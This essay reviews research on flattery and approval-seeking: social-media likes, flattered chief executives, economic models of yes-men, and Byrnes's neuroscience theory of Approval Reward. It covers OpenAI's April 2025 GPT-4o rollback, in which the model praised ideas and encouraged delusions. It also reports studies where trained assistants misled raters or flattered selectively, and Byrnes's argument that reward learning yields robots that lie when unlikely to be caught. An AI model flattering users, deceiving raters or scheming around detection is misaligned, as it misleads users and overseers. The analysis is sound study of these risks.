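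Twitter users expressed more outrage the day after their outrage earned more likes and shares, but the effect was small. If someone who usually got 5 likes and shares got 10 for an outraged tweet, her predicted outrage the next day was 2–3% higher, after adjusting for how much she tweeted, how many followers she had and how much feedback her other tweets received. The effect was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, as one would expect if they had already learned what their followers liked.

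People whose networks were more politically extreme also expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and responded less to feedback. Brady and colleagues suggest that these people had learned what was normal by reading their feeds, and so relied less on likes. The gambling game with coloured backgrounds also tested reward against imitation, but here both seem to matter. However, angry people may also seek out extreme company, and Brady and colleagues accept that their Twitter data can't separate this from learning.

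Two experiments with 120 people each tested whether likes cause people to post more outrage. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more and more often. Those who had seen mostly outraged tweets favoured outrage from the first choice and learned less from the likes.

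These experiments show that people can use likes to work out what an audience wants. But the researchers had told participants to get as many likes as they could, so the experiments provide little evidence of how much people want likes without being told to seek them. The meme experiment provides better evidence, although it concerns how often people post.

*Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* reports that readers were more likely to react positively to a message when its opinion was close to their own. It found this pattern in responses to Spanish politicians' tweets. This suggests that likes don't reward outrage in general, and that someone who learns from likes is partly learning to agree with her followers, much as a chatbot may learn to agree with its raters.

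Brady and colleagues' study doesn't show whether she comes to believe it, because they measured what people wrote, not what they felt. Brady, Luo and colleagues later surveyed Twitter users for *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, asking how outraged they had been when they wrote their messages. Readers consistently overestimated the writers' outrage. Feelings may change as well, since *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* links using the site to a rise of 0.19 standard deviations in reported outrage. That figure is a correlation and doesn't isolate the effect of likes.

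### What flattery does to a chief executive

People who like a post usually have nothing to gain from it, but people who flatter someone at work often want something. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) studied the people being flattered. In January 2001 they surveyed the chief executives of large US companies, along with other managers and directors who dealt with them. The final sample had 451 chief executives, and 3,135 of their colleagues replied.

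On average, the colleagues reported exaggerating a compliment about the chief executive's strategic insight 3.64 times in the past year, and agreeing 3.31 times with the executive's view on strategy when they didn't fully share it. In an earlier interview, one manager described praising a chief executive for leading his company through a bad period. The manager "didn't mention" that industry conditions had been improving at the same time and might have been the main reason for the recovery.

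The researchers also asked colleagues to rate each executive's strategic judgement and leadership, and asked the executives to rate themselves. They measured overconfidence as the gap between the two ratings. Executives with higher social status, such as those with seats on prestigious boards, received more flattery. Executives who received more flattery were more overconfident, and overconfident executives changed strategy less when their companies were doing badly. Companies that changed strategy less did worse over the following years.

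None of these links is very strong. Flattery had a correlation of 0.24 with overconfidence, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in overconfidence. Flattery's correlation with later strategic change was −0.29. But flattered executives whose companies were underperforming were up to 64% more likely to lose their jobs, according to *Mirror, mirror* (Henretty, 2012), an article on the study from Stern's business school.

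The survey also recorded colleagues' private opinions, much as Asch's written answers did, by asking them what they thought of the executive as well as what they had said to him. How much they flattered him was almost unrelated to what they thought of him (a correlation of −0.03). The survey counted only praise that colleagues admitted was exaggerated, so we shouldn't expect it to match their real opinions closely. Still, an executive would have learned almost nothing about his ability from the number of such compliments he received.

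Executives evidently noticed the compliments, since their counts closely matched their colleagues'. They were apparently worse at noticing the exaggeration. Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which people readily recognised flattery of others but were less suspicious of flattery aimed at themselves. A compliment also prompts people to search their memories for evidence that it is true. If several colleagues say the same thing, it starts to look like a consensus, even when they all have the same reason to say it.

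Flattered executives heard about as many problems with performance, competitors and strategy as other executives did, so the data don't support the idea that flatterers do their damage by hiding bad news. The flattered executives seem to have interpreted the news differently. Park and colleagues think overconfident executives blamed the economy or their subordinates and kept a strategy that wasn't working. If they are right, mentioning the rent may not be enough to help the woman with the bakery plan once the friend has convinced her that she can overcome any difficulty.

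The researchers did not assign executives to be flattered, so something other than flattery could explain the results. Confident people might attract flattery, for instance. The results held when the researchers adjusted for how overconfident executives had been a year earlier, using the 313 executives for whom they had that data, and when they adjusted for a measure of narcissism. These checks make it more plausible that flattery caused the results, but some other difference between flattered executives and the rest could still explain part of them.

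### Why honest workers become yes-men

Colleagues flatter chief executives because executives can do them favours. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that a firm can produce the same behaviour just by trying to make its employees work hard, even if nobody wants to be flattered.

Suppose a café chain asks an analyst to find out the monthly rent on a new street. The true rent won't be known until the lease is signed, so his manager can't pay him for being right, but she has her own rough estimate. If he investigates, his estimate will usually be closer to hers than if he guesses, because both depend on the real rent. Paying him more when his estimate is close to hers therefore gives him a reason to investigate.

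It also gives him a reason to find out what she thinks. In a simplified version of the model, the manager's private opinion is $m$, the analyst's own finding is $w$, and $h$ is a hint he has picked up about her opinion, perhaps from a remark in the lift. His pay falls with the square of the distance between his report and $m$, so his best report is his best guess at her opinion rather than at the rent.

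Let $v_w$ and $v_m$ be the variances (average squared errors) of his finding and her opinion as estimates of the rent, and $v_h$ the variance of the hint as an estimate of her opinion. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped, and he knows nothing else about the rent, the best report is a weighted average of $w$ and $h$. The weight on the hint depends on what the firm pays for:

$$\text{paid for matching}:\ \frac{v_w+v_m}{v_w+v_m+v_h}\qquad\qquad \text{paid for the truth}:\ \frac{v_w}{v_w+v_m+v_h}$$

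Suppose he finds a rent of 4,000 francs, the hint suggests she believes 2,000, and the variances $v_w$, $v_m$ and $v_h$ are 1, 2 and 1. If he is paid for the truth, he puts a quarter of the weight on the hint, because her opinion is evidence, and reports 3,500. If he is paid for matching her figure, he puts three-quarters of the weight on the hint and reports 2,500. His report is then 1,500 francs below his own finding, of which 500 are due to informational conformity and 1,000 to the pay scheme.

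The size of the distortion depends on how well he can read her. If he has no idea what she thinks, $v_h$ is enormous, both weights shrink to zero, and he reports 4,000. If he knows exactly what she thinks, he repeats it and has no reason to investigate.

Prendergast concludes that firms may sometimes do better to give up incentive pay so that their workers stay honest, and that the incentive to conform tends to centralise decisions. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue instead that firms can get both effort and honest reports with a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract. If they are right, yes-men result from how firms usually pay people rather than from subjective evaluation itself.

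Advisers may also distort their advice without any such pay scheme, if the listener can ignore them. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares the decision-maker's interest in the projects' success but ignores the value to her of choosing none. Under some conditions, he recommends whichever project looks better to her, even when another would be better for both of them.

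RLHF resembles the café chain. Developers often can't check whether an answer is right, so they reward it for matching somebody's judgement, and the prompt may reveal what that judgement is likely to be. Training makes agreement more common whenever agreeing answers tend to earn larger rewards, even if the model doesn't reason like the analyst.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that users' ratings of replies to their own messages might encourage more sycophancy than hired workers' ratings. The café example also suggests why this might be so. A user who rates a reply to their own message is both the person who gives the hint and the judge. This makes $v_h$ small, and the analyst reports least of what he found when $v_h$ is small.

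### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

ChatGPT users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model trained partly on those ratings. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how users soon complained that the chatbot praised almost any idea and even encouraged delusions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

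OpenAI explained the episode twice. In a brief post on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The developer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin". Willison (2025) much preferred the longer account of 2 May, which he compared to the report an engineering team writes after an outage.

That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains its updates. After supervised fine-tuning, it applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and brought in newer data. Each change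 had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose praise for the bakery plan scores 0 on the main signal and 2 on the thumbs signal, while a warning about the rent scores 1 on the main signal and 0 on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the warning wins by 0.8 to 0.4. At 60%, praise wins by 0.8 to 0.6. Only the weights have changed, and the developers may still think of the main signal as the main one. OpenAI didn't publish its actual weights.

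Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and no one explicitly reported sycophancy.

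OpenAI then chose the users' approval over the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it must have seemed, because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should get more of them whether or not its advice has improved. The test also measured which of two answers users preferred and how they used the product. Flattery could improve those results too, since people in experiments prefer flattering answers and want to return to a chatbot that gives them.

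OpenAI doesn't say why users in general objected within days to something that users in the test had liked. One possibility is that the test recorded reactions to single conversations, in which a compliment may just seem deserved. After the release, people could see what the chatbot was telling others. If people are better at spotting flattery aimed at others, as the research that Park and colleagues cite suggests, they may have noticed it more easily in strangers' conversations than in their own.

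OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to what expert testers find, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. On feedback, it promised in its first account to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not promise in either account to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the second, it called user feedback critical to its decisions and said it was responsible for interpreting that feedback correctly.

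Long-term satisfaction should be a better guide than an immediate reaction, but it isn't the same as endorsement, because a user can be satisfied with a chatbot for months without learning that its advice was bad.

OpenAI said that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had probably amplified the problem. This is more cautious than the common reading of the episode as proof that thumbs ratings make models sycophantic. Restoring the old version fixed the problem but removed every change at once, so the recovery doesn't show which one was responsible. To test the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to train two versions that differed only in that signal, and neither account reports such a comparison. The explanation is believable, though, because in Williams and colleagues' experiments, training a model on simulated users' ratings alone taught it to mislead them.

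### What keeps flattery in check

People have reasons to hold back from flattery even if nobody has trained them to. The friend will see the woman again after the rent bill arrives. Others may tell her what he didn't, and she may then stop trusting his compliments. These reasons restrain people less in practice than it might seem, and a chatbot mostly lacks them.

Repeated dealings restrain a flatterer only if someone connects the bad outcome with the flattery. The executives in the survey dealt with their colleagues for years, yet the harm fell mainly on people other than the flatterers. The flattered executive lost his job and the company lost money. Earlier research that Park and colleagues review found that managers who flattered a chief executive were more likely to get his recommendation for a seat on another company's board.

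A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has, in a sense, repeated dealings with a user. But memory doesn't make it accountable for what it said, because nothing in standard RLHF later corrects the woman's thumbs-up if the bakery fails. Memory may even make the chatbot more likely to flatter her, because it gives it hints about what she likes to hear. OpenAI reported that it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

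Rivals' opinions help when the rivals want different things. One honest partner greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments. An executive whose advisers all want board seats gets little independent advice. Someone who talks to a chatbot alone has no one else to disagree with it. She can ask a second chatbot, but if its developer trained it on similar ratings, it may have the same bias, and the answer will look more convincing if both chatbots agree.

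*Too Naïve to Lead* found, across seven main and six supplementary studies with 4,612 participants in total, that observers often thought leaders who did favours for flatterers had naively fallen for the flattery. This gives leaders a reputational reason not to reward flattery when others are watching, which makes flattery less likely to be rewarded. But it restrains the leader more directly than the flatterer, and it has no effect in private.

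Conversations with chatbots are usually private, and one user's opinion of a model doesn't change how it treats the next user. The model has no reputation to protect during a conversation, but the company that makes it does, and in April 2025 that was an effective check on sycophancy. OpenAI said that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and most of them would have encountered much the same default personality. So many people saw the same fault that they could compare their experiences, and the company withdrew the update in less than a week.

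A person who flattered everyone in the same words would soon be caught in much the same way. Careful flatterers vary what they say and choose whom they flatter. If a public chatbot learned to do this, as Williams and colleagues' assistant did, most users who compared notes would find nothing wrong with it.

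## A theory of how the brain makes approval rewarding

Some people don't flatter because they might be found out, but people also pass up flattery when nobody would ever know. Suppose a woman on a train shows her bakery plan to the man in the next seat. He could praise it, enjoy her smile and get off at the next station, but some people in his place would raise a concern about the rent. Steven Byrnes thinks that Approval Reward, the innate drive he proposes, can explain both why her smile is rewarding and why some people would speak up. He based the theory largely on general principles of neuroscience and everyday experience. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he says that his "armchair hypothesizing" still needs experimental data.

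### What a genome can't specify

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out random and learns all its content from experience. The steering system, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives, and the genome specifies its circuits in detail. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* compares the learning system to an artificial neural network, which also starts with random weights and adjusts them through training.

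The steering system can respond to hunger because hunger changes the levels of certain hormones, and a genome can build cells that detect a hormone. There is no comparably simple signal when a man learns that Zoe, a colleague, admires him. He formed his concepts of Zoe and of admiration over the years, and his cortex stores them as unlabeled patterns of activity that would be different in another man's cortex. Byrnes imagines the cortex's contents as a vast list of entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". The steering system has to produce pleasure in response to the right pattern, although no genome could specify in advance which pattern that would be. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a system are connected to things outside it.

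The genome couldn't make approval rewarding just by picking out a type of information, such as speech about oneself. Someone may be delighted to hear from Jun that Xiu finds her cute, but might feel nothing if Jun named Fang instead, even though the two sentences sound much alike.

The problem is this hard only if the cortex starts without social concepts, a claim Byrnes calls "rock-solid in my mind". If genes build some social knowledge into the cortex, the other mechanisms he proposes are less necessary.

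### From a face to a feeling

Byrnes's solution starts with detectors that a genome can specify, such as a brainstem circuit that might respond to small, skittering shapes. The circuit would be crude, reacting to some centipedes and missing a spider that sat still. But parts of the striatum and amygdala, which Byrnes calls short-term predictors, could learn which thoughts tend to come just before that reaction, such as thoughts of cobwebs or a dark corner of the basement. Their output can set off the same reaction, so a person may shudder when told there is a spider behind her.

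The predictors could easily learn the wrong association. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the predictors might learn to link Taylor Swift with fear. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by first forcing attention onto the spider, and that the predictors learn only while attention is on what the eyes are seeing.

He thinks people detect one another in a similar way. Faces, voices and ways of walking trigger innate detectors, which switch on a signal in the steering system that roughly means "I'm thinking about another person." Predictors then learn to switch on the same signal for people who aren't in the room.

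Suppose Zoe walks in looking tense. The signal for another person turns on and briefly shifts her colleague's attention away from the sensations in his own body. The part of his cortex that represents feelings no longer has to match those sensations, so for a fraction of a second it represents tension, which fits his thoughts about Zoe. A predictor that learned from his own past tension then signals tension to the steering system. Because the signal for another person is on, the steering system can treat the tension as hers. The predictor must not learn during this echo of Zoe's tension. Otherwise, because his own body isn't tense, it would learn to stop responding to hers, and the echo would fade.

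How much her feeling matters to him depends on whether he regards her as a friend or an enemy, and on how much seems to be at stake when he deals with her. Byrnes identifies the stakes with a brief jump in physiological arousal. A simplified formula for the resulting reward is

$$r = f \times a \times v$$

where $v$ is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, $a$ is the arousal, and $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Suppose Zoe is displeased, so $v=-1$. If she is a friendly neighbour, with $f=1$ and $a=0.5$, the reward is −0.5. If she is a friendly boss, with $a=2$, it is −2. If she is a hated rival and equally important, it is +2, and he enjoys her displeasure. The numbers are invented, and Byrnes suspects that the real relationship isn't simple multiplication, since very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

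So far this explains why someone would want Zoe to be happy, but not why he would want her to be happy with him. Byrnes proposes that the circuit responds most strongly when she makes eye contact, turns to face him or says "hey". She is almost always thinking about him at those moments, so the feelings that reward or punish him most are largely her feelings about him. In his account, the desire to be liked therefore doesn't require a separate circuit. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he names four kinds of reward that the same circuit would produce.

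| | They are thinking about you | They are thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| A friend, or someone you look up to | Approval Reward: you want them to like you and what you do | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy |
| An enemy | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer |

The predictors also let a person get a reward just by thinking. Someone who puzzles over an odd remark for an hour and then realises it was a compliment enjoys it at that moment, even with nobody else there. Byrnes argues that the reward itself has to generalise to thoughts in this way. If a spider brought a penalty only while it was visible, a person could end the penalty by closing her eyes, and would soon learn not to worry about unseen spiders.

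### Cells that nobody has found

As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has identified the cells that would register friends and enemies. He guesses that they form two groups in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, because two groups of cells there control hunger and fullness in this way. That shows that a brain can work like this, but not that it does so for friendship. To find the signal that another person is on one's mind, he proposes locating the innate face detector, tracing where its output goes and testing those targets one at a time. Brain scans are little help in identifying such circuits, because they can show the striatum responding to praise but not which small groups of cells caused the response. Byrnes feels fairly good about the brief echo of another person's feeling, but calls the circuit he builds from it speculative and "oversimplified at best". He published a revised version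 of the theory as a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026).

Whether sympathy and the wish for approval share a circuit is also uncertain. Byrnes finds the idea elegant but says there could just as well have been two, three or seven circuits. Some people crave admiration but feel little compassion, which seems hard to explain if both come from the same circuit. He replies that the balance between them depends on which moments trigger the circuit. Someone who barely notices people in the distance but responds to eye contact will learn mostly to want to be liked. He suggests that many autistic people find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it, and so learn sympathy more than a wish for approval. This would be a third explanation of why the autistic children in Chevallier and colleagues' experiment didn't praise the experimenter's drawing, besides weaker social motivation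 and trouble working out what she thought of them.

The reply makes the theory hard to refute, because the theory can then accommodate almost any mixture of sympathy and approval-seeking. Byrnes does predict that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked this prediction and doesn't consider it a strong one.

He also thinks that low arousal is the root of sociopathy, and that sociopaths therefore feel little Approval Reward. In Overgaauw and colleagues' study, women with many psychopathic traits conformed as much as the other women. This is mild evidence against his idea, though a person can conform without caring what the group thinks of her.

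### Credit, prestige and norms

If Approval Reward exists, it should make people want credit for whatever pleases others and want to avoid blame for whatever doesn't. Byrnes thinks these desires motivate much helpfulness, as well as sugar-coating, feigned ignorance and sycophancy. The friend who praises the bakery plan gets his reward as soon as the woman smiles, months before the rent bill arrives.

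People would also want others to like and admire them in general, which amounts to seeking prestige. Some theorists treat everything else as a means to prestige. On their view, a man enjoys bringing Zoe good news because she will think more highly of him afterwards. Byrnes thinks her pleasure is rewarding in itself and the gain in prestige is incidental, but he concedes that both views predict nearly the same behaviour.

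The theory predicts that approval matters most when it comes from someone important. Byrnes's nine-year-old son badly wanted his parents to laugh at his jokes, but hardly cared about the approval of a four-year-old who idolised him. Byrnes considers himself frank and independent, but on the few occasions when he has talked to famous people he admires, he has felt an unusually strong urge to please them. This would help explain why colleagues flatter chief executives even when they aren't seeking a favour. The ordinary explanation, that people flatter executives to gain something such as a board seat, can also apply.

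People follow norms out of the same desire, applied to a way of life. Thirteen-year-olds copy the tastes of seventeen-year-olds and ignore or mock those of forty-year-olds. Byrnes thinks rebels are usually following the norms of someone else they admire, perhaps a film character.

Approval Reward less easily explains why people punish those who break norms. Being honest wins approval from anyone who likes honesty, but punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty. They would have no reason to take it that way unless they had already seen people punish what they dislike, so something other than approval must have started the practice, though approval might keep it going.

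Byrnes replies in two steps. He first imagines two sisters, Alice and Beth, whose parents will buy only one kind of food. Alice wants pizza and Beth argues for sushi. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice begins to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. Approval plays no part in this. Everyone sees many such scenes and learns that people get angry at what they think is bad.

In the second step, people use that pattern. Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. If Carol gets angry at Ella for lying, Doris will infer that Carol values honesty too, and Carol enjoys that prospect. The same process would work for baggy jeans, so it can explain why people mock harmless clothes. The first step depends on Beth's advocacy turning her into an enemy, and Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out in detail how that happens.

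A separate account of how norms began gives that step some support. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that human ancestors were hunting in groups about 1.8 million years ago. Everyone at a kill could see who took more than a fair share, which left less for everyone else. They would have resented this even without an existing norm or an audience to impress. Parents would then have had good reason to approve when their children shared, since a greedy child could grow up to be excluded from the hunt or attacked with weapons.

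### Pride and the imagined audience

Imagining a friend's approval is less rewarding than getting it, but it is easy and people can do it at any time. Byrnes thinks most people do it perhaps 10,000 times a day, usually without noticing, and that pride is the pleasure they get from it. After someone important compliments one of his blog posts, he feels an urge to reread it. He now thinks that as he rereads, he is imagining that person reading each paragraph and liking it.

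On this view, pride explains how people manage to work towards distant goals. Someone who goes without things now to buy a car in three months may also get an immediate reward, because she enjoys feeling sensible every time she puts money aside.

Pride would also influence which desires people regard as their own. Suppose a man likes both reading and walking. If his friends admire walkers, he will tend to see walking as what he really wants and reading as a temptation, and the reverse if they admire readers. Byrnes argues that thinking about oneself usually involves some sense of how one looks to others, so having a desire seems good when other people would admire it.

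The biologist Robert Trivers, in *The Folly of Fools* (2011), and Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), explain flattering self-images differently. They argue that people hide selfish motives from themselves because this helps them hide the motives from others. A man who believes he praised a plan out of kindness is more convincing than one who knows he praised it to get a loan. Byrnes doubts that evolution could build an instinct specifically for self-deception. Such an instinct would have to recognise which learned thoughts reveal an embarrassing motive, which is another grounding problem.

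Both explanations predict that people will describe their own motives too favorably. If self-deception evolved to help people deceive others, it should be strongest where a convincing lie would benefit them. Byrnes would instead expect people's self-image to follow what their friends admire, even where they would gain nothing by deceiving anyone. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in ordinary life because the motives people admire are often also the ones they benefit from claiming.

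### Lying and getting caught

Byrnes contrasts Approval Reward with what he calls behaviourist reward, which depends only on outward acts and their results, not on what the learner is thinking. Suppose an engineer presses a reward button whenever she sees her robot following the rules. She has to keep the button secret because a robot that knew about it might want the button itself and try to seize it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes predicts that the robot will develop a "desire to be noticed following the rules", rather than the pride in following them that she might hope for.

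He gives the reasoning in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). No engineer catches every lie, so in practice she punishes only the lies she notices. Suppose a lie gains the robot 1 if it works and costs it 9 if she catches it, while the truth earns 0. If the chance of getting caught is $p$, the expected reward for lying is

$$(1-p)\times 1 - p\times 9 = 1-10p$$

A robot that learns to maximise its reward will lie whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%. If the engineer gets better at catching lies, the robot will tell fewer, but it will still earn the full reward for any lie it can predict the engineer will miss.

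Byrnes thinks a capable robot is unlikely to learn the simpler rule of never lying. Programs that play Pac-Man learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue, and "don't lie unless it is safe" is no more complicated. He compares a learner that has often been caught lying to a prisoner who has failed to escape several times. The prisoner has learned that those attempts were bad ones, but will still walk out if a riot leaves the gate open. The argument assumes that the learner has got away with some lies and can tell when a lie is safe. A weak learner, or one that has seldom lied successfully, might well learn never to lie.

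The reward in RLHF is behaviourist in this sense, because a reward model scores the text of an answer. This is how Wen and colleagues' models could win more approval without being right much more often. But Byrnes's worst fears are about future systems with much more powerful reinforcement learning.

Approval Reward isn't behaviourist, because the steering system receives signals from predictors that respond to thoughts. A man planning to deceive Zoe may picture her finding out, which is unpleasant before he has done anything and even if she never does. If considering the lie reduces his reward by 2 in the example above, the lie's expected reward becomes $-1-10p$, which is negative even when $p$ is zero. Believing the lie is safe doesn't immediately remove the discomfort, just as knowing that a spider is in a sealed box doesn't immediately make it comfortable to sit on the box.

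The discomfort may be slight, and people can avoid it. *Social drives 1* describes several ways people escape the displeasure they feel at another person's suffering, and Byrnes thinks they work for disapproval too. People can think about something else, come to see the other person as unimportant or an enemy, or persuade themselves that the person is fine. Because the reward responds to thoughts, a plan to deceive is unpleasant only if the person recognises it as one. The friend at the dinner table can therefore avoid the unpleasant thought of misleading her by never looking closely at the rent.

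People can also change whose approval they imagine. In a comment on Byrnes's essay about human intuitions, a reader reported replacing his usual imagined judge with a fictional character he chose. He wrote that he had been too selfless, but afterwards began to take pride in doing things for his own benefit. This is one person's account of his own mind, but it is what we would expect if the theory is right.

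In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers whether the desire for approval still makes people behave well when they don't fear exposure. He writes that when he is tempted to be dishonest, he usually pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist in his imagined dialogue concludes that honesty depends on some chance of discovery, and that people behave badly when they have unchecked power. The optimist points out that people can care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character. A cartoon character can't catch anyone, and there is nothing to gain by deceiving it. The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's view stayed fairly humble despite holding great power in Singapore for 30 years. The pessimist replies that an imagined audience may stop influencing people who don't have occasional contact with a real one.

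Both could be right about different periods. The imagined judge can restrain a person today even when there is no risk of being caught, while years of experience with real people keep the judge convincing. Byrnes concedes in his essay on behaviourist rewards that he hasn't explained there exactly how his argument fails for rewards that respond to thoughts, so the contrast is still a promising hypothesis.

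### Praise and praiseworthiness

Adam Smith discussed a similar puzzle in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). "Man naturally desires, not only to be loved, but to be lovely," he wrote, meaning that people want to deserve love as well as receive it. He also distinguished the love of praise from the love of praiseworthiness. He thought a woman who wears make-up should get little satisfaction from compliments on her complexion, because they aren't really about her. He also thought someone who has acted well can be content even if nobody hears of it.

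Smith thought that the love of praiseworthiness did not come entirely from the love of praise. People who wanted only approval would be content to seem fit for society. They also had to want to be fit for it, so he concluded that nature had given them both desires. Byrnes tries to explain both with only the desire for approval. In his account, a person first enjoys real approval, then the thought of approval, and eventually can be proud of an act that nobody saw.

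Smith's imagined judge, the impartial spectator, is fair and knows the facts. Byrnes's imagined judges, however, are whichever friends and idols come to mind, and they may be neither fair nor well informed. Private pride shows that a person has internalised a standard, but it isn't evidence that the standard is good. A teenager can feel proud of his jeans while alone in his room, no longer needing anyone to see them, whether or not the jeans deserve praise.

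Praiseworthiness in Smith's sense is close to endorsement, since both depend on the judgement of someone who has the relevant facts. In the bakery example, Approval Reward will push the friend to praise the plan if he pictures the woman smiling tonight, but to mention the rent if he pictures her opening the first rent bill and remembering what he said. The theory explains how either thought could motivate him, but it explains much less about what would make him think of the bill.

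Smith also noticed that poets worry a great deal about how the public receives their work, while mathematicians often don't care. He thought this was because a mathematician can check a proof, but a poet is never quite sure that a poem is good and looks to other people's opinions for reassurance. People who seem to want approval may therefore be looking, in part, for evidence of whether their work is good.

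### Whether evolution aimed at status

Evolution may have trained people to want status itself. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that people recognise and pursue status whether their society awards it for wealth, technical skill or success in war. They plan careers over decades to get it, in professions that didn't exist when human brains evolved. The essay contrasts this with men's sexual preferences, which respond to specific visible features and persist even when a man learns that a particular woman is infertile. The desire for status doesn't seem to depend on a similar list of features, since people seek a reputation even on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face.

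If this is right, evolution can turn an abstract concept into a goal, and the grounding problem is less serious than Byrnes thinks. One commenter objects that the argument may be backwards, because people may use the word "status" for whatever human drives lead them to pursue. He adds that learning that grooming is a mark of status among some primates didn't make him want anyone to groom him.

Byrnes replied that the drive for approval has to start with meetings in person, where the brain can detect faces and eye contact, and then generalise to similar situations such as online conversations. The mechanism works because "I am happy" and "you are happy" share the concept of happiness, which the brain has already connected to its own feelings. It wouldn't work for an arbitrary idea like spreading one's genes.

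He also pointed out that people could get approval without status if they become addicted to sycophantic digital friends. A private compliment from a chatbot doesn't raise anyone's standing, so people who wanted only status should eventually lose interest in them, but people who want approval may keep coming back. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more eager to return to a chatbot that affirmed them. This fits Byrnes's view, but they may also have wanted to return because they thought it gave good advice.

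In *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White explain prestige by the advantages of learning from others. They argue that people do well to copy the most skilled person around, and that they offer deference in exchange for the chance to watch and learn. On this account, flattery began partly as a way to get that chance. This is mostly compatible with Byrnes's theory, since Henrich and Gil-White explain why evolution would make people value the company and good opinion of experts, while Byrnes tries to explain how a brain could do it.

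Byrnes would disagree with Henrich and Gil-White about why people try to please a boss whom nobody admires. He used to think that a person's approval matters in proportion to how much we admire them, but now thinks it depends on how much seems to be at stake. The approval of a mediocre boss should then be very rewarding, as long as we don't see her as an enemy. In Henrich and Gil-White's terms, people who defer to her because she can fire them are responding to dominance, and their eagerness to please is closer to fear than to admiration.

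According to the psychologist Mark Leary's sociometer theory, self-esteem works like a gauge, and a drop in it warns people that others may be about to reject them. In one experiment, Leary and colleagues (1995) told some participants that they would join a group and others that they would work alone. Those left out rated themselves lower than those included when they were told the group had made the choice, but not when they were told the assignment was random.

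Approval Reward also predicts that result, and both theories make self-esteem depend on other people. They differ in how they explain pride felt in private. If someone feels proud when imagining praise from a cartoon character, Leary's gauge is giving a false reading, whereas Byrnes expects such pride as a side effect of letting thoughts trigger reward. Leary can answer that most private acts might one day come to light, so it is sensible for the gauge to respond early. This explains feelings about a secret lie better than it explains pride at a cartoon character's imagined praise.

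### A taste learned from parents

The most direct challenge to an innate drive for approval is the idea that children learn to value it. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* points out that a contented parent usually means warmth, food and gentle touch, and an angry one means loud, unpleasant noise. A child can learn this connection the same way she learns that chocolate is nice and fire hurts. After enough of this learning, which psychologists call secondary reinforcement, she values approval for its own sake. The paper accepts that an innate taste for approval could play the same part in spreading norms, and its proposal shows only that it isn't necessary for this.

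Others who study how culture evolves disagree. Castro and Toro also give approval a central role, but they seem to assume an adaptation specifically for responding to it. Henrich argues that people are genetically predisposed to follow norms. Cecilia Heyes thinks that the social motivation and general learning abilities children are born with can explain much more of human social thinking than such theories allow.

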